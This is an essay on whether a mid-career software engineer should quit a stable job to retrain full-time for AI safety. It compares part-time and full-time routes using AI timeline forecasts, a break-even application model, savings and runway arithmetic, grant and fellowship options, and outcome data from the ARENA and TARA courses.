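# Whether to quit a stable job to retrain full-time for AI safety

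## The two routes and the arguments for each

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. AI companies, universities, governments and nonprofits employ people to do it. Many people who want these jobs are already some years into a different career, and they usually need study and practice to qualify. They can retrain by one of two routes. On the full-time route, they leave their job and live on savings, a grant or a fellowship stipend while they retrain. On the part-time route, they retrain and apply for jobs while still employed, on full or reduced hours.

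*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, a 2025 essay by Dan MacKinlay, uses the invented example of Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-30s. It appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Alice gives about a tenth of her income to charity, and her savings would cover six months of spending without a salary. Suppose also that she has never done any machine learning.

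On the full-time route, Alice would quit her job and then, within six months, learn the basics of machine learning, build something to show people, and find an employer. If her money ran out first, she would go back to ordinary software work. On the part-time route, she would do the same things on evenings and weekends, after workdays that already use up a lot of her concentration. *AI safety technical research*, a review by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes a rough hiring test from Google DeepMind, which is that a candidate who can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours is probably worth interviewing. Three hundred hours is under eight weeks of full-time work, or about seven months at ten hours a week.

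A fellowship is a selective, fixed-term programme of mentored work, usually with a stipend. MATS is a 12-week AI safety research fellowship that provides a stipend and housing. ARENA is a five-week, full-time course in London that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety. TARA, in Australia, teaches part of the ARENA curriculum on Saturdays over 14 weeks. People who wanted a career transition grant, which covers living costs during a move into a new field, used to be told to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The fund had made small grants, many of them to individuals, since 2017, but it announced in 2026 that it was closing.

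### What 80,000 Hours tells people to do

80,000 Hours now focuses mainly on AI, a change it described as a bet that might not pay off. Its staff want more people in the field, and its cofounder, Benjamin Todd, talked through a three-month plan for getting there on its podcast. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Todd, credits the written guide, "How to get into AI safety in 3 months", to Matt Beard, one of the organisation's career advisers. Beard claims that efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can make the switch in that time.

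Beard's plan can begin without quitting a job. It starts with a couple of dozen hours of basic reading and listening, at about 30 minutes a day over coffee or on the commute, which takes roughly seven weeks. The aim is to be able to talk to someone at an AI safety conference for half an hour and leave them thinking that you understand the main problems and a few possible solutions.

Beard's next step is a "ladder of cheap tests", each small enough for a weekend or a few evenings, such as taking a free technical course or writing a blog post about a think tank's report. Finding the work dull is a useful result. Beard also advises people to start applying before they feel ready, and suggests spending about a quarter of the effort on dream jobs, half on the main target, and some of the rest on safer jobs that build skills outside AI safety. People without much relevant experience may need a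 year in one of those safer jobs first.

Beard never tells readers to quit. Beard thinks half an hour a day over a few months will take someone further than a couple of frenzied weekends, and that people should start doing the work part-time, on their own, before anyone offers them a job. Alice could try this for three months without telling her manager.

Beard has advised hundreds of people and reports that almost everyone who found work in the field had followed these steps. But this leaves out the people who followed the same steps and didn't find work, so Alice can't use it to estimate her own chances.

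How much preparation someone needs also depends on the job. Todd says a couple of months can be enough for operations, communications and policy. For technical research, 80,000 Hours says strong software engineers could apply right away for roles running experiments, even without a machine learning background, while other people may need several years of preparation. For many people, the best test of fit is an ordinary machine learning engineering job. Many also find studying alone hard because it offers so little structure or mentorship. For Alice, this seems to favor changing employers or joining a course over studying by herself for six months.

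### How much time is there?

The argument for hurrying rests on forecasts. In the interview, which 80,000 Hours recorded on 7 May 2026, Todd describes three scenarios:

- The people at the leading AI companies are right, and within a couple of years they build an AI that can do AI research by itself. That speeds up further progress, and AI that can do almost any job at a computer arrives around 2030, or even in 2028 or 2029.
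- The same thing happens more slowly. Bottlenecks, and perhaps slower growth in computing power, push the automated researcher into the early 2030s.
- The current approach runs out, or becomes too expensive to scale up, and progress stalls for what could be several decades.

Todd doesn't claim to know which is coming, but he cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who estimates a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028.

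How a person should respond depends on how much more useful they could become by waiting. Work done in the shortest scenario may count for more, because the world will be less prepared and fewer people will be working on the problem. But a student who has just started college can do little by 2029, and after ten years of rising through government they might have ten or a hundred times the influence. Todd pictures one curve for a person's growing ability to help and another for the shrinking value of each extra helper, and the best time to aim for is where they cross. For younger people that usually means the middle scenario. Established people have less to gain from more preparation, so they can concentrate on the short one. He thinks most people shouldn't act as if only the next three years matter.

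Alice is nearer to the established end, so she has reason to move soon, but that doesn't by itself mean she should resign soon. If the next two or three years are decisive, spending one of them as a full-time student would also lose valuable time, so the urgent step is to apply.

MacKinlay's essay makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. In the basic model Alice stops work, applies for jobs as they appear, and returns to her old job if her runway ends without an offer. On average the attempt breaks even when the chance that any one application succeeds is

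p = c / (r × s × H)

Here c is what a year out of work costs her, r is the number of jobs she applies for in a year, s is how much more she values a year in the new job than a year in the old one, in dollars, and H is how many years ahead she is looking. MacKinlay puts the cost of a failed six months at $25,000, so c is $50,000. Suppose Alice makes two applications a month, values the new job at $25,000 a year more than the old one, and looks three years ahead. She would then break even with p at about 2.8%, which gives her about a 28% chance of getting at least one offer in six months. MacKinlay argues that a person who cares a lot about the work can rationally make an attempt that will probably fail.

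With a two-year horizon, the break-even chance rises to about 4.2%, because Alice has less time to earn back what she spent. So short timelines make the unpaid gamble harder to justify, unless a year of work is also worth more when time is short, which Todd thinks may well be true. But s already includes the dollar value Alice puts on her own future usefulness, which is the least certain number in the calculation.

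MacKinlay admits that the model is generous to Alice. It treats applications as independent, when someone who doesn't suit one safety job probably doesn't suit the next, and it assumes that her old job will still be there. A bigger problem, I would say from the arithmetic itself, is

 that Alice doesn't have to resign to send two applications a month. If she sends them from her current job, c falls to almost nothing and nearly any chance of success is worth taking. Resigning pays for itself only if it raises r or p, which in practice means that full-time study has to make her a much stronger candidate. MacKinlay holds p fixed, so the model can't settle that.

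The essay also considers what would have happened without Alice. If she wins a post that someone nearly as good would otherwise have filled, the world gains only the difference between them. That difference stays modest when candidates are fairly similar, however many apply, but it can be large when a few are vastly better than the rest, because winning against a large crowd then suggests that Alice is one of those few. Nobody has measured how unevenly talent is spread among applicants in AI safety. MacKinlay concludes that, unless it is very uneven, someone in Alice's position would probably do more good by donating the money. In a revised version, *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, MacKinlay adds that the problem is probably milder for people early in their careers, who have less to lose by switching.

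### Tired evenings

The best argument for quitting is that working on AI safety in the evenings may not be enough. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argued the opposite in *Changing the world through slack & hobbies* (2022). He suggested taking any pleasant job with decent hours, working on AI safety for fun, and looking for funding once there is a plan worth funding. Paid safety work brings time, money and colleagues. But a hobbyist can choose projects for their importance, while someone who needs to be paid straight away also has to consider what is fundable, and compromises on both.

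Byrnes himself had a full-time job and two young children when, in 2019, he began reading and commenting on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety discussion takes place. He explored a couple of unusual research directions, taught himself neuroscience, and made enough progress to win a grant for full-time research.

One reply came from a software engineer, close to two years into a job at a startup, who had tried this and failed. The engineer talked regularly with an alignment researcher and had the modest goal of writing a short article extending one paper, but never finished it. The engineer had little free time, mostly at the end of draining days, and the paper turned out not to be centrally about AI safety. So the engineer negotiated a raise, kept expenses low, saved, and planned to quit and do research unfunded. The engineer still advised others to try research as a hobby first and,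 if that fails, to save enough for at least three months off, and probably no more than twelve.

This is decent evidence that the part-time route can fail for reasons unrelated to ability, but not that the full-time route works, because the engineer was writing before resigning. More free time also wouldn't have fixed the choice of paper. Another commenter pointed out that picking a workable research project takes a mentor, unusual luck or talent, or years of study.

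Byrnes has a partial answer on energy. At his old job he sometimes worked on laser sensors for self-driving cars, which he loved, and sometimes on military navigation, which he didn't love. His safety hobby went faster during the navigation work because his mind was free to think about safety in the shower. An engineer with an absorbing day job may get less done at night than one who is slightly bored. But a duller job doesn't help someone like the startup engineer, who was both bored and drained.

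A reader of Byrnes's draft raised a different worry, that side projects have no clear point of failure. Someone who never tries very hard can always excuse a lack of results, and the reader knew of people who had put huge effort into projects that went nowhere and would have given up sooner after a proper full-time attempt. Byrnes replies, in effect, that people shouldn't do that, since a hobbyist can drop a project at any moment, but this doesn't address the complaint that they don't. Beard's low-commitment tests are a better remedy, provided that each has an end date and somebody else looks at the result. A rejected application is also a clear failure, and applying takes an employed person an evening or two.

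Byrnes's other examples deserve some suspicion because he lists only people whose spare-time projects grew into well-known organisations and leaves out the hobbies that came to nothing. He concedes that the spare-time route is in some ways a terrible plan.

### Keeping the salary

The clearest reason to stay employed is competition for jobs. Successif, which advises people moving into the field, reports in *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* that a single role can draw hundreds of applicants and sometimes over a thousand. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in technology, law, policy and other fields described the move as the most complicated career transition they had made. Larkin (2026) explains in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that programmes run once or twice a year with short application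 windows, and that by October many of the coming winter's cohorts had already closed. Someone who resigns at the wrong time can use up half their savings waiting for applications to open.

A supporter of leaving can argue that if the field is that crowded, a few hours a week won't make anyone stand out. Some people do get in fast, like the engineer in *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy*, who had a job three months after leaving software. But stiff competition also lengthens the search, and a long search is the biggest risk for someone with a fixed runway.

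The most direct advice on this in 2026 was for people who had already lost their jobs. After layoffs at Meta, Jen, who had left Google the year before and now organises an effective altruism community in San Francisco, urged tech workers to consider AI safety and to apply "in parallel, not instead". She advised them to continue their ordinary job search, add a few safety applications, and go deeper only if they got interviews or other real signals. If that is right for people with no job to give up, it applies even more strongly to Alice, who has one. A commenter added that their own organisation had recently turned down good candidates because it didn't have enough places, and saw this as a reason for people to volunteer.

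Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, made an earlier case for patience in *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (2023). Karnofsky thought it bad to rush into a mediocre fit, and better to stay out of AI jobs while building skills and waiting for a great one. In the meantime, Karnofsky advised people to build up the financial and psychological ability to switch later, and to "jog, don't sprint". The advice to wait is partly out of date, because Karnofsky then put the chance of AI that automates science within about 15 years only at "more than 10%", and waiting is riskier if Clark's 60% by 2028 is anywhere near right. The warning about fit holds up better, because urgency doesn't make the wrong job suit someone, and Karnofsky had seen all-or-nothing commitment damage people's judgement and mental health.

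One EA Forum commenter argued that bold career moves are often less risky than they look for talented people who plan ahead, and gave the example of a 1940s physics professor whom government agents ask to move to New Mexico and work on a secret weapon. That is a good time to quit, but the professor has been offered another job, while Alice would be leaving without one.

### Three or four days a week

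A compromise, which one LessWrong commenter thought more people should consider, is to work a normal job three or four days a week and do AI safety on the other one or two. This addresses the complaint about tired evenings, because the studying happens during the day, on days set aside for it. At one day a week, 300 hours of study would take about nine months, and at two days, under five. Alice would still earn a reduced salary, so she could keep going long after six months of savings would have run out.

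Her employer has to agree to a four-day week, and some employers will still expect five days of work. One free day a week also isn't enough for a full-time course like ARENA.

Another commenter in the same discussion preferred a different compromise, taking an ordinary AI job, ideally building applications. The commenter thought that safety was too crowded for most junior people and that the skills carry over. Others objected that the skills carry over less well than hoped and that colleagues change people's minds. One knew someone who disliked advertising, came to like it more after joining Google, despite hearing no new argument, and liked it less again after leaving. Alice would run less of that risk by cutting her hours at her current job.

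If she wants a longer block of study, she can ask for unpaid leave before she resigns. MacKinlay's model assumes that she can return to her old job if the attempt fails, and a written agreement with her employer would make that true.

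## Paying for the time: savings, grants and stipends

Unpaid leave would protect Alice's job, but it wouldn't pay her rent. How long she can manage without a salary depends on her runway:

runway in months = savings ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)

Savings here means money Alice can get at quickly. Income means whatever still comes in after her salary stops, such as rent from a lodger or pay for a day's contract work. As an invented example for her six months, suppose she takes home $5,000 a month, spends $3,000, gives $500 to charity, and has $18,000 saved.

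Savings have to cover the months of study, the search for a safety job and, if that search fails, a second search for an ordinary job. With six months of savings, Alice could study for four months and have two left to find safety work in a crowded field. If she found none, she would be looking for software jobs with no savings left.

Doubling her savings to $36,000 would give her 12 months, which she might divide into four of study, six of searching for a safety job, and two of fallback. At the end of month ten, with $6,000 left, she would have to start applying for ordinary jobs, even if her last interview had gone well.

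Two months of fallback may be too few. 80,000 Hours' *Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months* reports that the average spell of unemployment in the US was over seven months in 2015, though graduates found work sooner. If Alice thinks she would need four months, her date becomes the end of month eight. She could also apply for both kinds of job at once, as Jen advised laid-off tech workers to do.

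### The same plan with some income

Suppose Alice leaves her job but does two days of contract work a week, which bring in $1,500 a month after tax. She then draws on her savings half as fast, so $36,000 would last 24 months. With three free days a week instead of five, she needs nearly seven months to study four months of material. The whole plan now takes about 15 months and leaves her with about $14,000. If her employer let her keep her old job at three days a week, she would take home roughly $3,000 a month, enough to cover her spending without using her savings.

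Or suppose she wins a six-month grant of $30,000 and sets aside $6,000 for tax. The remaining $24,000 covers her study and the first two months of her search, with $6,000 to spare. If her search takes another six months, she finishes the year with $24,000 left.

Runway doesn't measure forgone pay. A year without her salary costs Alice $60,000 in take-home pay. The $36,000 she lives on isn't an extra cost, because she would have spent it anyway. Someone with rich parents or large savings can have plenty of runway and still give up more pay than the attempt is worth to them.

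| Alice's plan (invented figures, starting with $36,000) | Time if every stage is needed | Savings left | Pay given up, less other income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings only | 12 months | $0 | $60,000 |
| Two days of contract work a week | about 15 months | about $14,000 | about $51,000 |
| Six-month grant, then savings | 12 months | $24,000 | $36,000 |

These figures leave out what an employer pays on top of a salary, such as pension contributions and, in the US, health insurance. If Alice had to spend $600 a month on her own insurance, her 12 months would shrink to 10.

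### How much to save first

A 2015 article by 80,000 Hours recommends that most of the people it advises have enough savings to live on for at least 6–12 months, and suggests that 12–24 months could be good for flexibility. Part of that is insurance against losing a job or falling ill. Someone who also wants the option of taking six months to change career, and has nobody to support them, needs another six months of savings.

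The article gives the example of Stephanie, an invented software engineer who might want to found a startup. She has $8,000 and spends $2,000 a month, so her savings would last four months. They would last eight if she halved her spending by renting out her room, moving in with her partner and cutting back on meals out and holidays. Like Alice, she has to budget for returning to work as well as for the attempt. She wants enough to cover three months in case she loses her job, a year to test the startup, and three more months to find work if it fails. That comes to 18 months, which at the lower spending means saving another $10,000.

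The 6–24 month range is 80,000 Hours' judgement and isn't based on data about how long career changers took to find work. It also has to cover people in very different circumstances. Unlike a single person with a spare sofa to sleep on, a parent with a mortgage mostly can't copy Stephanie's cuts.

80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide puts more weight on the fallback. *Career capital* treats runway as something to build up alongside skills and connections, because it makes big career changes easier. *How to make your career plan* tells readers to write down a "Plan Z", a temporary way to pay the bills if everything else fails, such as going back to a previous job or moving in with family. Anyone who finds their Plan Z unacceptable may need to spend a while building a safety net first. The guide's example of a sensible risk is Bill Gates, who had made sales before he considered dropping out of Harvard,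 and who negotiated a year's leave.

Alice can build her safety net faster by giving less. 80,000 Hours advises people without enough runway to cut back their donations but keep giving something to maintain the habit. *Earning to Save*, an EA Forum post, suggests that newcomers to effective altruism give around 1% of their disposable income and save at least 10% of their net income until they have substantial runway. Alice now saves $1,500 a month, so she would need a year to get from $18,000 to $36,000. If she cut her giving to about $50 a month, she would need a little over nine months.

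80,000 Hours points out that saving individually is also wasteful. If four people each have a one-in-four chance of needing $20,000 this year, each has to save the full $20,000, but together they could put $5,000 each into a pot and on average have enough. The difficulty is deciding who deserves a payout and who is freeloading, which is much the same decision a grantmaker has to make.

### After the LTFF

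EA Funds, the group of donor-supported funds that ran the LTFF, says the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, or a little under $43,000 each on average. Some went to organisations, so the average doesn't show what a typical career changer got. One guest fund manager said people trying out alignment research normally got about six months of funding at 70% of what they could have earned in industry, with further funding if they did well. The 30% reduction was meant to deter people who only wanted the money. The manager said that someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70%, and someone who could earn $50,000 might get the full amount. For Alice, 70% would have been roughly $3,500 a month after tax, enough to live on without using her savings.

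The fund still had about $3.7 million when its managers decided to close it. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explains the decision in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. In 2017 few other funders made grants in AI safety, but several now run large programmes, including some for career transitions. The managers also had other work they thought would do more good. Some of the grants that excited Parikh most, including some to individuals, created legal work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. He had begun to base what the fund would consider on what the charity could handle.

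EA Funds had earlier admitted that some applicants to its funds had waited too long for decisions. It had also planned to hire new leaders for the LTFF and probably rename it, but in August 2026 it announced that it would close the fund instead. Parikh thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own reputation. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through a new platform, Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so was to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

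The successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, accepts applications from individuals all year, and they don't need an introduction. It supports training for researchers and practitioners, and its grants are typically $10,000–$150,000. But when EA Funds launched it, they argued that the field already has plenty of courses, fellowships and upskilling grants but lacks new organisations. Someone who wants four months to learn machine learning is therefore eligible but isn't the fund's main target. Its starting money of about $1 million would pay for only about two dozen grants of the LTFF's average size. The new team chose not to promise a response time and warned that the first few months would be slow.

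Lightcone Commons is bigger. It is run by Oliver Habryka, a former LTFF manager, who expected the funders in its first round to give away $15–25 million. Evaluators rank applications in the order they would fund them, and funders choose which evaluators to follow. Individuals can apply from most countries, though Habryka has found it almost impossible to send money to India or Russia. The application has only four required parts, but it is built around a project. Evaluators may also be comparing a person's study plan with established organisations seeking the same money.

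The first round closed to applications on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due by about 23 October and payment within a month of those. The next recommendations are due around 23 January 2027. Habryka set the application deadline two months before each set of recommendations, so on a strict reading, someone who applies in December 2026 will miss the January set and wait until about April. Replying to a complaint about such waits, Habryka said they should average about two months after the first round, and that monthly rounds might begin in early 2027. Some applicants can hear much sooner from "direct grantors", who can each spend a budget on their own authority. Habryka wants most successful applicants in future rounds to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks, but planned only a limited number of these direct grants at first.

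### BlueDot and Coefficient Giving

Two other programmes better fit someone in Alice's position. BlueDot Impact, a UK organisation that runs AI safety courses, offers $20,000–$200,000 to people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. According to BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, the application form takes about 45 minutes and a decision takes about two weeks. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million across 84 of these grants, a mean of about $63,000, though a few large awards could put the mean well above the typical grant.

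BlueDot looks for "concrete recent action", not just an intention to enter the field. Research, writing, policy work, organising and professional achievements outside AI safety can all count. Applicants have to show that the money would improve their attempt, for example by letting them start sooner or aim higher. They don't have to show that they could never make the move without it. They also need a serious guess about where they could contribute and a way to test it, but not a fixed career plan.

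Recipients can't keep even a part-time job. They send weekly updates, have regular calls with someone at BlueDot, and write a report at the end. If they find a full-time role early, they return whatever is left. The grant therefore works rather like the insurance pot that 80,000 Hours imagined, since it supports people while they are looking and stops when they no longer need it. Under these rules, Alice couldn't combine the grant with the contract work in the table, or count on keeping six months' money if she found a job after three. BlueDot doesn't employ its grantees, so they have to work out their own tax.

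Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is slower and more flexible. According to its *Career development and transition funding*, it aims to review proposals within six weeks, although it may take longer, and applicants in a hurry can ask for a faster answer. The written part is short, with 250 words each for the proposal and a personal statement.

Coefficient Giving is open to paying for independent study. Its examples include a former senior machine learning engineer who wants six months to study and explore careers in AI risk, and a management consultant who wants three months partly to apply for jobs, so a grant can cover some of a job search too. It also funds master's degrees and PhDs, which BlueDot generally doesn't. It takes applicants from any country, whereas there are more than 20 countries, including China and India, where BlueDot can't send money.

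Coefficient Giving also treats other income differently from BlueDot. Recipients must report any pay or funding they receive during the grant, and Coefficient Giving may then change the grant's amount or length. It once supported a student through four months of part-time self-study and internships. Someone who wants to keep some paid work therefore has a better chance of agreeing terms with Coefficient Giving than with BlueDot. However, Coefficient Giving may turn down a promising applicant who could get equivalent support elsewhere.

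In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot "for the next several weeks", while keeping the final decision on its own grants. That period should have ended long ago, but anyone applying to both may want to ask whether they still share applications. If they do, applying to both improves the chance of funding less than it would if each evaluated applications independently.

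### Asking before resigning

Alice can apply for any of these grants while she still has a job, so she doesn't need to spend her savings while she waits for an answer. BlueDot wants people who are *ready* to work full-time, and Coefficient Giving has funded a Microsoft engineer who used the grant to quit. If Alice resigned before applying, a six-week wait would use about $4,000 of her savings. A three-month wait would use $9,000, and Lightcone Commons planned roughly that long between its first deadline and payment.

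The two-week and six-week figures are the funders' own estimates, and nobody has published how often they meet them. *Find funding fast*, by Manifund, which also funds AI safety projects, warns that some funders take months while others confirm in days. Alice should therefore wait to give notice until she has a signed agreement with an amount and a payment date.

The same order works for a fellowship. For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and a separate $12,000 computing budget. Even if Alice kept spending $3,000 a month, mostly on rent for a flat she wasn't living in, she would finish with over $6,000 left before tax. Applications closed on 18 January and the programme began in June, so applicants could keep earning a salary for months after applying. MATS says that about 75% of its fellows continue into a funded extension of 6–12 months.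 The other quarter need a job or their own savings after 12 weeks, and applicants can't know in January whether they will be among them.

Evidence is the harder condition to meet. To persuade BlueDot that she is already moving into AI safety, Alice has to have done something recently, and unless she is out of work, she will have done it around her job. Beard's weekend tests also help here, because a finished project or published article can go straight into an application. Many people will therefore have to study part-time without funding before they can get a grant to study full-time.

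This is hard for someone like the startup engineer, who may have to show a funder finished work before getting the time to do it. A strong record in the day job might be enough, since BlueDot accepts "analogous" work. A smaller grant might also help. BlueDot's *Grants* lists Rapid Grants of up to $20,000, which take about 15 minutes to apply for and can pay for a person's time and living costs. BlueDot has made 1,359 of them, totaling $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. That is a month's spending for Alice, so it would cover a month of unpaid leave, in which she could perhaps finish one piece of work to show the next funder.

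## What full-time study buys over part-time study

A month of unpaid leave would almost cover ARENA's five weeks. TARA shares part of ARENA's curriculum, so comparing the two gives some idea of what time away from work adds. The comparison is rough, because neither course had a control group and they chose their participants very differently.

### Five weeks in London

ARENA ran its eighth course, ARENA 8.0, from 25 May to 26 June 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that several AI safety organisations share. An optional first week covered the basics of neural networks. The second week covered transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The third was on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and the fourth was on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how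 it behaves. Most days combined a lecture with coding exercises in pairs, and teaching assistants were available to help. Participants spent the last week on their own projects.

ARENA received 571 applications and used a form, a coding test and an interview to select participants. It gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. Twenty-seven people started and 26 finished. Few of them were much like Alice. Twelve had PhDs or were working towards them, eight were already in AI safety work or fellowships, and only one was working as a software engineer when the course began.

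Participants rated their own skills out of ten before and after, and guessed how long each week's material would have taken them to learn alone.

| Subject | Before | After | Weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | about 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Participants' guesses of how long they would have needed to learn the four subjects alone add up to 9.6 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching. Little of that gap comes from evaluations, which they thought they could have learned almost as quickly alone, so Alice could reasonably study that subject in her evenings.

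These are people's opinions of their own progress, and nobody tested them at the end. Most thought their first ratings had been about right, but a sizeable minority said they had underrated themselves at the start, which makes the gains look bigger than they were. The 9.6 weeks is a guess about something they hadn't tried. Several found the interpretability week too fast, and some got through only about half the material.

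On the last day of the course, six participants had confirmed full-time AI safety jobs that would start within four months, but all six had secured them before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about through being at ARENA or LISA. Eight more were applying, five planned to apply later, and one was aiming for work that combines AI safety and biosecurity. The last day is too early to expect many jobs to have come from the course.

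### Fourteen Saturdays in Australia

TARA ran its first course in Sydney and Melbourne from 1 March to 31 May 2025. Participants met every Saturday from 9:30 to 5:00 for a one-hour lecture and exercises in pairs, with a teaching assistant helping remotely. They also studied an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week outside class, not counting the last three weeks, which were for projects.

Each teaching Saturday at TARA covered about one day of ARENA. There wasn't time for everything, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning, the subject that ARENA's participants thought would take them longest to learn alone. Several people at TARA asked for it afterwards.

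The organisers admitted 21 of 46 applicants based on their application forms, without a coding test or interviews, and 19 finished. Everyone paid a deposit of AU$150 and got back AU$165 if they attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and completed a project.

According to TARA, 45% of participants were full-time professionals. Two participants dropped out, so even if both were professionals, most of the professionals must have finished, which is encouraging for Alice. But the group was small, and its members had volunteered to give up their Saturdays.

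The course cost about AU$899 per participant to run. The organisers admit in TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* that this understates the true cost, because they were volunteers or living on other grants. Participants paid only a deposit.

By the end, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme and three had part-time AI safety roles that grew out of their projects. Six months later, TARA reported that 29% had won further fellowships and 29% had moved into AI safety roles, but did not say how many people it had followed up. *Zac Broeren's quick takes* (Broeren, 2026) reports that after one year, 9 of the 15 graduates TARA tracked had found a fellowship or an AI safety role. Even if none of the four untracked graduates had, that would be 9 of 19, or 47%.

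That is a good result for a course that takes one day a week, but some of the nine might have done as well without it. It also can't show that TARA leads to more jobs than ARENA, because TARA counted jobs after a year and ARENA counted them on the last day.

TARA has grown a lot since. Its founder, Kyriacos (2026), reported in *Yanni Kyriacos's quick takes* that it had accepted about 75 people across six Asia-Pacific cities for the first round of 2026, with nine places still open. The organisers listed reinforcement learning among that round's topics. They were considering 12 cities for the second round, from Auckland to Delhi. The one-year job figure covers only 2025 graduates, whose course was much smaller.

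### Counting the hours

If a day on either course contains six hours of work, excluding lunch and breaks, ARENA's 25 days come to about 150 hours. TARA's 14 Saturdays come to 84 hours, and home study during the 11 teaching weeks adds about 38, for a total of roughly 120 hours plus any time spent on projects at home.

| Estimates | Calendar time | Hours a week | Total hours | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
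| ARENA 8.0 | 5 weeks | 30 | 150 | Everything, with a one-week project |
| TARA in 2025 | 14 weeks | about 9 | about 120 | No reinforcement learning, three-week project |
| All of ARENA at TARA's pace | 25 weeks | about 9 | about 235 | Everything, with a project |
| Alone and full-time, as ARENA's participants guessed | 9.6 weeks | 30 | about 290 | Everything except the project |

TARA's organisers supplied the 25-week figure. The hours beside it are based on the assumption that people would keep up the same amount of home study throughout.

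On these estimates, TARA's participants spent over nine hours on each day's worth of ARENA material, compared with six at ARENA. Perhaps TARA's participants needed time each week to remember where they had stopped. They may also have done more of the exercises, since people at ARENA often ran out of time. Six of ARENA's 26 participants wanted a longer course, mostly to review what they had learned.

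ARENA is 20 weeks faster than the same material at TARA's pace, not counting the wait for a place. Applications for ARENA 8.0 closed on 8 March, 11 weeks before it started. Someone who began studying at TARA's pace that day would have been almost 16 weeks into their 25 when ARENA finished, so the full-time student would be only about nine weeks ahead. The full-time student could have kept their job until late May, because ARENA sent out its decisions on 15 April.

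ARENA doesn't pay a stipend, but it covers housing, food and travel. Alice would lose about $5,800 in take-home pay over the five weeks. If she spent 9.6 weeks learning the same material alone, she would lose about $11,000 and have to pay for her own food and rent.

### Hours, structure and contact

Full-time study usually means more hours. On a course like ARENA, it also means an external structure and daily contact with people who work in the field. If Alice resigned and studied alone on her savings, she could count only on the extra hours.

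Four months of full-time study at 30 hours a week would give her about 520 hours, far more than the 290 she might need to work through ARENA's material alone. If evenings leave her too tired to learn anything, studying full-time could help a lot. Otherwise she could spread the 290 hours over evenings and weekends and keep her salary.

Structure is harder to create when studying alone. TARA's participants estimated, on average, a 41.8% chance that they would have finished the ARENA curriculum independently, and 9 of the 19 put their chance at 30% or lower. About 90% of those who started TARA finished it, but TARA was shorter than the ARENA curriculum and left out a difficult subject. People who have just enjoyed a course may also underestimate how well they would have done without it. One ARENA participant didn't think the course had taught the material much faster, but valued it because "it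 provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

Resigning wouldn't give Alice that structure, and an empty week may take more self-discipline than two fixed evenings. While still employed, she could get some structure by finding a study partner, agreeing on a deadline, and giving a friend a deposit to return when she finishes. ARENA also runs a Slack group for people studying its material independently.

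*Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, the organisers' account of the Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp, describes how 12 people studied ARENA's material remotely for five weeks, with a timetable but little company, then met for a week of projects. About half studied full-time and covered everything. The rest studied part-time, and a teacher helped each of them choose the most useful parts.

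The organisers encouraged pair programming, but it happened only a few times. Participants lived in very different time zones, worked at different speeds, and hadn't got to know each other. Several were very stressed, but a short chat with the teacher helped, as did a lighter workload in some cases. Someone studying alone on savings wouldn't have that teacher. The organisers didn't compare how much the full-time and part-time groups learned, so their account doesn't show which was better.

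Contact with people in the field is the hardest of these to replace, and it may matter most for finding a job. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the strongest evidence in a candidate's favour was having worked directly with someone the employer trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Organisations have too few senior people to supervise beginners, so a bad hire does them a lot of harm.

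ARENA's participants rated the value of being at LISA 9.4 out of 10, and many said they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner. When ARENA asked for the most valuable thing they had gained, 12 of the 26 mentioned personal connections and 18 mentioned machine learning skills. But meeting researchers over meals is different from working with them. Some of the employers MATS interviewed thought even a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell whether someone could work independently, so five weeks of exercises will rarely produce the sort of reference they want.

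TARA offered regular contact with other learners but much less with researchers, and its organisers thought they should have done more to introduce people to the field. Even so, three participants turned their projects into part-time roles. Alice could try for a part-time role in the same way, by doing a small project with a researcher while she keeps her job. If she quit and lived on savings, she would have more time for this, but she would still need to find the researcher.

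Most people can't choose ARENA, since fewer than 5% of applicants finished the eighth course. For the ninth, in October, ARENA (2026) again expected to accept only around 30 people. Someone it turns down still has to choose between studying alone full-time and studying part-time, and resigning wouldn't give them the structure or contact they would have had on the course.

### What coding agents change

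Coding agents, AI tools that can write and test software with little help, have changed what at least some employers look for. Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that, on engineering skill, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team mostly cares how productive a candidate will be with strong coding agents. The team allows these agents in every engineering interview and expects most candidates who choose not to use them to fail.

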